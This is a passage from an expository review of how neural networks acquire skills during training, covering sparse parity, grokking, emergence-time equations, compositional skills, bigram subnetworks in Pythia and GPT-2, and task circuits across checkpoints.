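Sparse parity is a toy problem made of random bits in which the researcher chooses what computation each skill requires and how often the skill is needed in training. Nobody knows either of these exactly for the skills of a language model. When the parity skills are independent of one another, a short equation predicts when a network will learn each one, and the predictions are fairly accurate for small networks. The equation can give the wrong order when one skill builds on others, as skills in language probably often do.

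### Finding three bits among forty

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. In sparse parity only a few positions count, and the network has to work out which ones from labelled examples. Suppose that each string has eight bits and that positions 2, 3 and 7 count:

| String | Bits at positions 2, 3 and 7 | Number of ones | Label |
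|---|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10010010 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00110010 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second string differs from the first only at position 3, which changes the label. The third differs from the first only at position 1, which does not affect the label.

A partly correct rule is no better than guessing in this task. A network that uses positions 2 and 3 but misses position 7 is right only half the time, because the bit at position 7 is 0 as often as it is 1. There are 56 possible sets of three positions in a string of eight bits, and 9,880 in a string of 40. A program that tried all 9,880 sets would usually need only about 20 labelled strings to find the right one. Gradient descent instead changes a network in small steps, and at first, steps towards the right rule bring almost no improvement.

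### Grokking: a few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks on strings of 40 bits with three relevant positions. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons:

f(x) = uᵀσ(Wx + b)

Here x is the string, with each bit written as +1 or −1. W and b hold the neurons' incoming weights and biases, σ turns negative values into zero, and u holds the outgoing weights. The sign of f(x) is the network's answer. Merrill and colleagues trained five networks, each with its own seed and training set. Each network trained repeatedly on only 1,000 strings, with weight decay, a penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero.

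The networks learned to classify every training string correctly but still did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, their test accuracy suddenly rose to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

To see what had changed inside the networks, Merrill and colleagues ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and found the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that gave the same answers as the full network. They call this number the effective sparsity, although a high value means a dense network. It fell by orders of magnitude as the test loss fell. At the end of training, three of the networks relied on six of their 1,000 neurons and the other two on eight.

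Merrill and colleagues followed those final neurons back through training. Until slightly before the jump in accuracy, their weights averaged about the same size as the other neurons' weights. Then they grew rapidly, while most of the others shrank towards zero. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew a little before the jump and then died out.

They also ran the final six or eight neurons alone at each stage, without altering them, and measured how often this subnetwork gave the same answer as the full network on test strings. This agreement is more informative than accuracy because the full network is only guessing before the jump. The subnetwork came to account for all the full network's answers only around the time of the jump. After the jump, the rest of the network did worse on its own.

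Merrill and colleagues interpret this as competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training strings and a sparse one that computes the rule. They attribute the switch to weight decay, which becomes the main influence on the weights once training error nears zero. Presumably a few strong neurons that compute the rule can fit the training strings with less total weight than hundreds of neurons that fit them piecemeal. The same pattern appeared with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant positions instead of three.

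They also think the growth of these neurons' weights probably causes the switch, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their method selects neurons with large weights at the end of training, so the selected neurons were bound to have grown more than the others. The timing of the growth is informative, but to show that it causes the switch, they would have had to keep those weights small and check whether the network still generalised.

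Three bits can form eight patterns, so a network can compute their parity with eight neurons that each respond to one pattern. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a version with six neurons, in which four neurons each respond to one pattern with a positive label and the other two cover the patterns with a negative label. They suggest that their networks use designs like these, though they infer this from the number of neurons in the subnetwork. Four neurons would be enough in principle, but none of the five networks learned such a solution.

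The dense subnetwork may do more than memorise. In a different experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division problems. Before grokking division, it got almost no test problems right. Before grokking addition, it had apparently already learned that a + b equals b + a, because its accuracy was better than chance and matched the share of test problems solvable by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training set.

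In these parity networks, the subnetwork becomes sparse just as the skill appears, whereas the agreement circuit in Pythia shrinks after the model has learned the behaviour. Test accuracy can also miss earlier changes. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which reuses Merrill and colleagues' parity task, reports that earlier studies of sparse parity and modular addition found measurable progress inside the network before it visibly generalised. But on a simpler task, deciding whether two whole numbers have the same parity, one such measure began to improve only about 50 passes through the data before the test loss did, and another changed at about the same time as the test loss.

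### Many skills with different frequencies

Multitask sparse parity, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many parity rules in one dataset, so researchers can study the order in which a network learns them. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) calculates when a simplified model learns each rule.

Each input begins with a row of control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by a string of random bits. The control bit that is on determines the one skill the example uses. If the control bits are 01000, for example, the label is the parity of the random bits at the three positions that belong to skill 2.

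The skills differ in how often they occur. Skill k has the frequency

P(k) = A / k^(α+1)

where A makes the frequencies add up to 1 and α sets how quickly they fall. With five skills and α = 0.6, as in Nam and colleagues' main experiment, the skills make up about 59.3%, 19.6%, 10.2%, 6.4% and 4.5% of the examples.

To track a skill, Nam and colleagues multiply the network's output by the correct answer (+1 or −1) and average the result over many examples of that skill. They call this average the skill strength, R_k. It is about zero when the network performs at chance and reaches a target value S when the network has learned the skill.

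Their simplified model has the form

f(x) = Σ a_k b_k g_k(x)

where g_k(x) is the correct answer if the example belongs to skill k and zero otherwise. The skills are therefore built in, and the model only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of skill k is R_k = a_k b_k, and training has to bring it from near zero up to S.

The two numbers a_k and b_k stand in for the two layers of a network. The gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k, and the gradient for b_k is proportional to a_k, so neither changes much while both are small. If they start out equal, the strength grows at the rate

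dR_k/dT = 2η P(k) R_k (S − R_k)

where η is the learning rate and T is the number of training steps. Growth is slow at first because R_k is small, fastest when the skill is half learned, and slow again at the end because little error remains. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

R_k(T)/S = 1 / [1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2ηP(k)ST)]

where R_k(0) is the strength at the start of training. Frequency and time appear only as the product P(k) × T. If all skills start at the same strength, they follow the same curve at different speeds, and a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to reach any given point.

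### Emergence times for three skills

The point of emergence here is the step at which a skill reaches a stated share ε of its full strength. Solving the curve for T gives

τ_k = ln[(S/R_k(0) − 1) / (1/ε − 1)] / (2ηP(k)S)

A real network learns more slowly than the simplified model because it also has to learn the parity functions, which are built into the simplified model. Nam and colleagues account for this by multiplying the simplified model's learning speed by a constant, B². They trained a network on a single skill and found that B² = 1/22 fitted its learning curve, so the network learned about 22 times more slowly than the simplified model.

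The calculation below uses their learning rate (0.05), target strength (5), frequencies and value of B². The starting strength is an assumption, set at 0.1% of the target. With ε = 5%, the logarithm is ln(999/19) = 3.96. For the most common skill, the emergence time is

τ₁ = 3.96 / (2 × 0.05 × 0.593 × 5 × 1/22) ≈ 290 steps

The same formula gives the other values, rounded to the nearest ten steps:

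| Skill | Share of examples | Step at 5% strength | Step at 50% | Step at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 290 | 510 | 730 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 890 | 1,550 | 2,220 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 1,710 | 2,970 | 4,240 |

Skill 2 takes about three times as long to learn as skill 1, and skill 3 takes almost six times as long. These ratios depend only on the frequencies, but the step counts also depend on the assumed starting strength.

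The network has almost finished learning skill 1 before skill 2 emerges, but skill 3 emerges while the network is still learning skill 2. In this example, the network would also finish learning skill 2 before skill 3 emerged if the starting strength were below about 0.008% of the target. The overlap increases further down the list because the frequencies of neighbouring skills become more similar.

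The frequencies explain the order of the skills, but the long wait before each one comes from multiplying a_k by b_k. Nam and colleagues also consider a version with a single number w_k for each skill. In that version, each skill's strength follows S(1 − e^(−ηP(k)T)), which starts rising at the first step, even for the rarest skill. Rare skills still take longer to learn, but they no longer appear suddenly.

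### Smooth total loss from sudden skills

The loss over all skills can fall smoothly even when the network learns each skill abruptly. By step T, the model has learned roughly the first K skills, where K^(α+1) is proportional to T. The remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the other skills, which falls as K^(−α) if there are very many of them. The loss therefore falls as

T^(−α/(α+1))

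With α = 0.6 the exponent is −0.375, so ten times as much training reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports measurements from networks trained on many parity tasks that occurred at different frequencies. The losses on individual tasks fell sharply at different times, but the drop in the weighted average was 22.6 times broader than the drop for the median task. Someone looking only at the average could easily have missed the separate transitions.

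However, a smooth curve is not evidence of underlying sudden transitions. Nam and colleagues' version with a single number per skill gives the same power law for the total loss, even though its skills improve gradually from the start. A researcher has to measure skills separately to tell whether a network learns them suddenly.

Real networks also follow the power laws only approximately. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports results from networks trained on multitask sparse parity with many settings of Adam, a common optimiser. The exponents at which the loss fell with longer training and with larger networks did not precisely match α under any of the settings.

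### Predictions for a small network and a transformer

Nam and colleagues tested their predictions on a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. It received five control bits and 32 random bits and trained on 4,000 newly drawn examples at each step. They had fixed B² using a network that learned only one skill. Without adjusting it, they predicted the learning curves for all five skills and compared them with the average of at least ten runs.

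The skills emerged in the predicted order and at close to the predicted times. This suggests that the extra work of discovering a parity function slows every skill by about the same factor. The predictions were less accurate towards the end of each curve, where the network took longer than predicted to reach full strength. Nam and colleagues attribute this to several neurons contributing to each skill and learning at different speeds. In their three-neuron example, the slowest contribution takes about twice as long as the others.

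Nam and colleagues made similar predictions for the amount of data and the size of the network. About 800 examples of a skill were enough for the network to learn it. With the frequencies above, a training set would need about 1,350 examples to contain 800 of skill 1, and about 17,700 to contain 800 of skill 5. When the training set had only a few examples of a rare skill, real networks learned less of that skill than predicted. Nam and colleagues speculate that the networks treat these few examples as noise in the more common skills.

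The best fit for network size was four neurons per skill, the size of the smallest solution that Merrill and colleagues describe. Their networks had 1,000 neurons for one skill and ended up using six or eight, so solutions may be more compact when a network has few neurons to spare.

Small networks sometimes learn a rarer skill better than a more common one. Among ten runs that Nam and colleagues list for a network with ten hidden neurons, one learned skill 4 but not skill 3, and another learned skill 3 but hardly any of skill 2. They suspect the cause was starting weights that happened to favour the rarer skill. The seed can therefore change which skills a network learns, even when the skill frequencies stay the same.

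The transformer experiment is a weaker test because it checks only the relative timing of skills. Nam and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and set α to 0.9. Under the formula, the emergence time of skill k should increase as k^1.9, so skill 2 should take 3.7 times as long as skill 1, and skill 5 about 21 times as long. Over five runs, the times at which skills reached 5% strength followed this rule. Nam and colleagues did not predict the full learning curves or the actual number of steps, which they had predicted for the smaller network.

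The equation does not explain grokking, because it assumes that a skill is equally strong on training and test examples and so cannot describe a network that has memorised its training set but cannot generalise. In the timing experiment, Nam and colleagues also drew new examples at every step, so their network had no fixed set to memorise, whereas Merrill and colleagues trained their networks on the same 1,000 strings throughout. The delays in the timing experiment came from rare skills and small starting strengths.

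### When one skill depends on others

In multitask sparse parity, learning one skill does not help with another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) calls this one of the task's main limitations and introduces compositional multitask sparse parity, in which some skills build on others.

As before, each control bit selects a set of positions, and the sets don't overlap. Now several control bits can be on at once, and the label is the parity of all the selected positions together. Suppose skill 0 uses positions 1, 2 and 3, skill 1 uses positions 4, 5 and 6, and the string begins 101110. Skill 0's bits are 101 and skill 1's are 110. Each set contains two ones, so each skill alone gives 0. With both control bits on, the six bits contain four ones, so the label is also 0. In general, the combined answer is the parity of the separate answers.

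The main experiment had four basic skills, each using four of 64 bits, and one combined skill that used all 16 of those bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on an equal mixture of all five skills, and another 40 on the combined skill alone. Each network could train on up to 2 billion examples.

In the mixed group, 27 of the 40 networks learned the combined skill, usually within 200 million examples. None of the networks trained on the combined skill alone learned it. Only a fifth of the mixed examples were of the combined skill, so the successful networks had typically seen about 40 million examples of it, whereas the group trained on it alone had seen 2 billion.

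The likely reason is that the basic skills break a hard search into easier ones. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that already computes the four basic parities can get the combined answer from those four results without finding all 16 positions at once.

If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer should help, since it could combine the basic parities that the first had computed. With one hidden layer of the same width, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined skill, and they learned it more slowly. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's number of weights did not help, and 16 of 40 networks learned the skill. But even the networks with one hidden layer learned much more from the mixture than the two-layer networks did from the combined skill alone. The mixture must therefore also help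 in a way that does not require a later layer to combine an earlier layer's results. Michaud and colleagues point this out but do not identify the mechanism.

The experiment also shows that frequency alone does not determine order. All five skills were equally common, so Nam and colleagues' equation would give them the same emergence time if they started at the same strength and were equally difficult. But the networks learned the basic skills first. If a common skill depended on a rare one, a network might learn the rare skill first.

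Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is fairly contrived and that effects this strong may not occur in real data. For example, they note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a large collection of text. In principle, a network can also learn the combined skill in their task as a single parity of 16 bits, without using the basic skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* avoids this with a stricter hierarchy that joins parities with NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Changing the order in which NAND joins the parities usually changes the answer, so the whole hierarchy does not reduce to one large parity.

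### Skills that pruning could not separate

Michaud and colleagues also tested whether different skills occupy different neurons. They trained networks on two families of skills that shared no positions, each with three basic skills and one combined skill. They then tried to remove the second family's combined skill while keeping the first's.

They ablated each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the first combined skill changed, and removed the neurons with the smallest effect. Accuracy usually fell quickly, but it often recovered after 1,000 more steps of training on that skill. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived.

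They removed as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first combined skill. In many networks, a little further training also brought back part of the second combined skill. Some neurons were important to both families, even though the families shared no input positions. The results varied greatly with the seed, and in some networks the skills were separate enough that pruning for one permanently removed the other.

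Michaud and colleagues were able to separate the skills by changing the network. They trained it further on the first combined skill and added a penalty called group lasso:

L = task loss + λ × Σ_g √(Σ_(i in g) θ_i²)

Here θ_i is a single weight, and each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty favors switching off whole neurons over making every weight slightly smaller. After 10,000 steps, pruning could remove many more neurons without destroying the first combined skill, and it could no longer recover the second at any level.

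Merrill and colleagues found clean subnetworks of six or eight neurons, whereas Michaud and colleagues' networks were entangled until a penalty was added. One likely reason is that ordinary training does not favor keeping skills separate. In Merrill and colleagues' experiment, weight decay favored a sparse solution from the beginning. They also trained each network on a single skill, so it had no other skill to become entangled with. If a researcher adds a penalty after training and then finds a sparse subnetwork, the penalty may have created it.

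Michaud and colleagues found a similar lack of separation in Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta. They tried to prune it to a smaller model that predicts only Python code, removing parts either at random or according to their attribution scores on Python. Attribution worked better at first, but the difference disappeared with further training. In one comparison, they removed half of the MLP neurons and 20% of the positions in the residual stream. When the model pruned by attribution had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

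They conclude that the model does not have a separate group of "Python neurons", or at least not one that attribution can find. For MLP neurons, attribution scores agreed fairly well with the effect of removing them (a correlation of 0.80 between the logarithms). For positions in the residual stream, the correlation was only 0.05, so the attribution ranking was close to random. The further training may also have rebuilt some of what pruning destroyed. Predicting Python code involves many different skills, so a narrower skill could still occupy a small part of the model.

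### Which assumptions are doubtful for language

Nam and colleagues' equation assumes that each example involves exactly one skill. *Position* (2025) explains that the model therefore learns a skill if and only if the training set contains an example of it and the model has the corresponding function built in, regardless of the other skills. In language, however, one prediction can involve several skills. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to recognise that "keys" is plural, identify it as the subject and choose the matching verb. These skills probably depend on one another, and training on one may change weights that another uses.

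The frequencies are also uncertain. A parity dataset labels every example with its skill, but ordinary text has no such labels. A model could get the verb right in "The dogs bark" by matching it to the nearest noun, without learning subject-verb agreement. That shortcut fails on "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher's definition of the skill determines whether both examples count towards it, and so changes P(k).

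All the skills in Nam and colleagues' experiment were parities of three bits, so they were equally difficult and one value of B² worked for all of them. If B² differed between skills, emergence time would depend on P(k) × B². A skill that was 10 times rarer but had a B² 20 times larger would emerge in half the time. Word counts alone are therefore unlikely to predict the order in which a language model learns its skills, and researchers have to measure that order from checkpoints.

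## Bigram prediction: a subnetwork for one of the first skills

A bigram prediction is a guess at the next token from the current token alone. Early in training, language models' predictions resemble bigram predictions, but later they diverge. At the end of training, Chang and Bergen could still extract a small subnetwork that makes bigram predictions, and removing it severely impaired the full model. Bigram prediction is therefore a good candidate for an early skill that later skills build on. But much of the information the subnetwork uses may be in the embedding tables, which Chang and Bergen kept in every subnetwork.

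### Counting pairs of tokens

Suppose "of" occurs 10,000 times in a collection of text and "the" comes next 2,500 times. A bigram model then gives "the" a probability of 25% after every "of", whatever came before. A unigram model ignores even the current token and always gives "the" its share of all tokens. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. The numbers here are invented:

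| Next token | Share of all tokens | Unigram surprisal | Share after "of" | Bigram surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5% | 4.3 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| a | 2% | 5.6 bits | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| course | 0.02% | 12.3 bits | 1% | 6.6 bits |

Bigram statistics help a lot with pairs like "of course", but they don't help with a verb whose subject is further back. After "The keys to the cabinet", a bigram model uses only "cabinet" to predict the next word, so it would probably favour "is" over "are".

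### The bigram stage of training

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, followed two transformers and two LSTMs through training. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. All four models' predictions first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while continuing to approach the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too. In one LSTM, surprisal at the word "lollipop" temporarily rose above the level of random guessing, because the network had learned that the word is rare but not yet which contexts make it likely.

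The unigram and bigram distributions overlap, so a model that learns only token frequencies also gets closer to the bigram distribution. Chang and Bergen therefore attribute the first part of this movement to unigram learning. The evidence for a bigram stage is that the models kept getting closer to the bigram distribution after they had begun to move away from the unigram distribution.

The stages are also visible in the text that models write. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five copies of GPT-2 small with different seeds. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". At about that step, the models' surprisals were closest to those of a unigram model, and later to those of bigram, trigram,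 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models on artificial text generated by drawing each token from the bigram distribution. In such text, only the current token helps to predict the next one. The models' loss on this text was lowest between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024 as they came to rely on patterns that the text lacks. It then fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics of a long passage from its earlier tokens.

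The same order appears in language models that are not transformers. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints, including some from the non-transformer models Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by the correlations with the probabilities of longer and longer sequences. Larger models later moved further away from the short-sequence probabilities than smaller ones did.

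### How the mask search works

These studies describe the full model's behaviour. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen learned masks over frozen models to find out which weights can produce bigram predictions. The task loss compares the masked model's predictions with the true bigram distribution, not with the actual next token or the full model's predictions.

Each weight has an adjustable number m, which can take any value. The weight's mask value is

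z = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Every m starts at 0, so every z starts at 0.5. The search divides the temperature T by 1.001 at each step, which makes z increasingly sensitive to the sign of m. If T starts at 1, a weight with m = 0.05 has a mask value of 0.51 at the initial temperature and 0.999 after 5,000 steps. By then, a weight with m = −0.05 has a mask value near 0.

The search stops when the number of undecided weights (z between 0.1 and 0.9) is less than 1% of the number with z above 0.9. Rounding every z to 0 or 1 then changes the subnetwork very little. Chang and Bergen ran the search with sparsity weights λ of 0, 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 for finished models, and 0, 1, 10, 100 and 500 for checkpoints.

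Every subnetwork keeps the input and output embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back) and the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the residual stream, because the masks do not cover them. The percentages below exclude these weights, which number about 200 million in Pythia 1B.

The score is the correlation r between the subnetwork's surprisals and true bigram surprisals over many tokens. It is easy to compare between models, but it ignores scale, so a subnetwork whose surprisals were all twice the bigram surprisals would still score 1.

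### Size and location in finished models

Chang and Bergen found subnetworks with correlations above 0.95 in all eight models they searched, which had between 70 million and 1 billion weights. The correlations barely improved once a subnetwork had more than about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. That is 12% of the weights searched in Pythia 160M but only 1.2% in Pythia 1B. A roughly constant number makes sense, because a larger model does not have more token pairs to learn.

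Much smaller subnetworks do nearly as well. For their detailed analyses, Chang and Bergen chose the sparsest one whose correlation was within 0.04 of the result with no sparsity penalty:

| Model | Weights searched | Weights kept | Share kept | Subnetwork's r | Full model's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 84.9 million | 7.24 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 805.3 million | 1.38 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |
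| GPT-2 small | 84.9 million | 0.90 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 707.8 million | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |

The first layer's MLP block holds more of the bigram subnetwork's weights than any other block. In the finished Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork is in MLP blocks and 17.9% in attention blocks. Most of the attention weights transform information rather than determine which earlier tokens the model looks at, and a bigram prediction depends only on the current token.

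The first layer also seems to turn activations toward the model's final next-token representation. Chang and Bergen measured the rotation needed to align the activations after each layer with that representation. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduces the median rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. In Pythia 160M, the bigram subnetwork alone reduces it from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. The effect is weaker in Pythia 1B's subnetwork, but much weaker still in random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each block.

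### What happens when the subnetwork is removed

When Chang and Bergen set the bigram subnetwork's weights to zero in a trained model, the model could no longer write sensible text. GPT-2 large, for instance, produced only line breaks. Removing the same number of weights from each block at random had almost no effect.

On its own, the subnetwork in Pythia 1B produces phrases such as "the best way to see the best way to the same time", similar to those from the GPT-2 models after 1,000 steps of training.

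The ablation shows that the model needs these weights, but not that it needs them specifically for bigram prediction. Chang and Bergen measured the loss on ordinary text, and damage to the first layer affects the input to every later layer. The random sets were also not matched for weight size. If the mask search tends to keep large weights, removing them would do more harm than removing typical ones, whatever their function. A comparison with equally large weights from the same blocks would help separate these explanations.

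### The bigram subnetwork at successive checkpoints

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B, and at 21 checkpoints of one of the GPT-2 models that Chang and colleagues had trained. At each checkpoint they fitted a curve through the results for the five values of λ. They used the curve to estimate the correlation for subnetworks of 500,000, 1 million and 10 million weights, rather than scoring masks of exactly those sizes.

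The bigram subnetwork has no clear starting point, because the date depends on the correlation chosen as the pass mark. At step 0, a search without a sparsity penalty reaches a correlation of 0.896 in Pythia 1B and 0.787 in Pythia 160M, so a pass mark of 0.75 would date the subnetwork to before training began. These correlations don't show that the untrained models can predict bigrams, since a mask search can create an ability from random weights. With a pass mark of 0.95, a subnetwork of an estimated 500,000 weights from Pythia 1B would fall just short even at its highest correlation.

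The subnetwork reaches that best point at about step 4,000, where the estimated correlation for 500,000 weights is 0.949. The full model's correlation with bigrams peaks more than 2,000 steps earlier. Between the two peaks, the full model becomes less like a bigram model while the subnetwork becomes more like one. The same happens in Pythia 160M and GPT-2 small, where the peaks are more than 1,000 steps apart. Chang and Bergen conclude that models continue to learn bigrams after the behaviour has become harder to see in their output, and suggest that a model has fully learned them when the subnetwork peaks.

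After step 4,000, the estimated correlation for 500,000 weights slowly declines to 0.919 at the final step, 143,000. The share of variation in bigram surprisal that the subnetwork explains, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 90% to 84%. The decline is smaller with more weights, and the best subnetwork in the finished model still reaches 0.987, compared with 0.632 for the full model. So bigram prediction can still be extracted through the end of training, but it takes more weights.

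One possible reason, according to Chang and Bergen, is that the model partly reuses these weights for more complex predictions. The subnetwork's spread to more layers and further into the attention blocks during training fits this idea. But the model might also need extra weights to bypass computations it has since added, even if the original bigram weights had not changed.

It is also unclear whether the same subnetwork persists throughout training. Chang and Bergen compare which layers the subnetwork's weights are in at different checkpoints, but not which individual weights they are. Their search finds a bigram subnetwork at every stage, mostly in the same layers. Counting the weights shared by the masks from steps 4,000 and 143,000 would show how much of the subnetwork stays the same between them.

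### How much is in the embeddings

Chang and Bergen also ran the search on models with random weights in every layer but trained embeddings. These searches used no sparsity penalty. They compared the results with those for the embeddings without any layers, and with a single linear transformation between the two embedding tables:

| What the prediction uses | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
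|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, masked | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Untrained model, masked | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random layers with trained embeddings, masked | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings, all layer weights removed | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| Trained embeddings and one linear transformation | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

Once the embeddings are trained, the search does about as well with random layers as with trained ones, although some layer weights are necessary, as the fourth row shows. The subnetwork's improvement across checkpoints up to step 4,000 could therefore come mainly from better embeddings, with little change in the layers that the mask covers.

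However, the search has a lot of freedom without a sparsity penalty, so a sparse search on random layers with trained embeddings would be a stronger test. If 0.17% of Pythia 1B's weights were enough in the random layers too, a sparse bigram subnetwork would not be evidence that the trained layers had learned bigrams. The ablation results count against this possibility, because weights that suited the search only by chance should be no more important to the full model than other weights.

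Chang and Bergen do not claim that a fully trained model makes a bigram prediction in its early layers and then refines it. They also note that other weights might be able to produce the same predictions.

### Overlap with general-purpose subnetworks

If bigram prediction is central to a language model, a search for the most useful weights overall should select many of the weights in the bigram subnetwork. To test this, Chang and Bergen trained masks to reproduce the full model's predictions instead of the bigram distribution. They compared each bigram subnetwork with the sparsest of these general-purpose subnetworks that was still larger than it.

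In Pythia 1B, the general-purpose subnetwork has 0.93% of the weights but contains 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork, or about 524,000 shared weights. Some overlap is expected because both subnetworks tend to use weights from the same blocks. But if each search had picked its weights at random within each block, the two would have shared only about 34,000. The actual overlap is 15.3 times as large. This ratio is 3.8 in Pythia 160M, 7.3 in GPT-2 small and 12.7 in GPT-2 large. Removing either subnetwork from the full model does similar damage.

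The overlap is less surprising given that the very sparse general-purpose subnetworks correlate more strongly with bigram predictions than with the full model they were meant to copy. With so few weights, bigram prediction is apparently the best way to reduce the loss, so both searches select for roughly the same thing. This is good evidence that bigram prediction reduces the loss more per weight than any other part of language modelling, but weaker evidence that the full model's more complex predictions depend on the bigram weights.

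### Does the early skill remain as a base for later ones?

Chang and colleagues argue that some of a model's abilities depend on others it acquires earlier. The order of learning is consistent with this view but does not establish it. Bigram statistics help predict nearly every token, so a model would learn them early under Nam and colleagues' equation for sparse parity, even if no later skill depended on them.

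The behaviour of later checkpoints is also ambiguous. Michaelov and colleagues found that late in training, models still give common words more probability than the preceding four words would justify, but that this bias is smaller in larger models. Belrose and colleagues speculate that larger models have room to keep their early statistics, whereas smaller ones partly forget them. Both could be true if large models retain the early skill but depend on it less when the context allows a better prediction.

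Models learn unigram prediction even earlier, and they seem to do it using a single direction in the final residual stream. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that this direction encodes how common each token is. When the model's final activations point further along it, common tokens become more likely. The direction does not exist in untrained models. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, the error in reconstructing token frequencies from it falls about tenfold within a few hundred training steps. This result is clearer than the one for bigrams, because a search of the untrained model already finds a bigram subnetwork that scores highly.

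Liu and colleagues also found that finished models use this direction heavily at the start of a passage and less as the context builds up. When they switched to an unrelated article halfway through, the direction's influence jumped and then declined again. In Llama 3.1 70B, its influence becomes negative after enough context, so that the model favours rarer tokens. Reducing the influence raised a smaller Llama model's score on school maths problems, while increasing it lowered the score, as did comparable changes in random directions. In these models, the early skill remains as a fallback for when there is little context, and relying on it less can help with a harder task.

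The bigram subnetwork may be more than a fallback, since removing it ruins the model's performance. But Chang and Bergen report this ablation only for finished models, in which later layers have had all of training to adapt to the first layer's output. They propose a more direct test: adding circuits for other skills to the bigram subnetwork and seeing how its predictions change. If adding an agreement circuit made it rank "are" above "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the same circuit failed without the bigram weights, agreement would depend on those weights, at least in the finished model. To find out whether agreement needs bigram prediction to develop, researchers would have to suppress the bigram weights during training and see whether the model learned agreement later or not at all.

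## Four task circuits in Pythia models of different sizes

Unlike bigram prediction, many skills depend on words further back in the text. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits for four of these skills as Pythia models trained. Models of very different sizes acquired the skills after similar amounts of text. In the one circuit analysed step by step, the algorithm stayed the same while individual attention heads gained and lost their roles. Later checkpoint studies build on this work, but it is less informative about early matching because each circuit only had to reproduce most of the full model's performance at the same checkpoint.

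### Four tasks and two measures

Each task pairs a prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer:

| Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Corrupted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Mary" |
| Pronoun gender | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | A woman's name replaces "Paul" |
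| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or above | "1732" becomes "1701" |
| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "keys" becomes "key" |

Tigges and colleagues used 70 examples for each of the first two tasks and 200 for each of the last two. They measured performance on the first two by the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong words, which equals the log-probability gap G. The last two tasks have several right answers, so the researchers subtracted the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones.

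The choice of measure affects when a skill seems to appear. If a model gives the correct verb "are" a probability of 1% and "is" a probability of 0.1%, the correct verb is ten times as likely, but the probability difference is only 0.009. This difference can grow as the model learns to give both verbs more probability, even if the ratio between them stays the same.

### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

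These circuits consist of attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the connections between them. Tigges and colleagues scored every connection with EAP-IG, an attribution method that uses integrated gradients to estimate how much the model's performance would change if that connection carried its activation from the corrupted prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections, up to 5% of the total, that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

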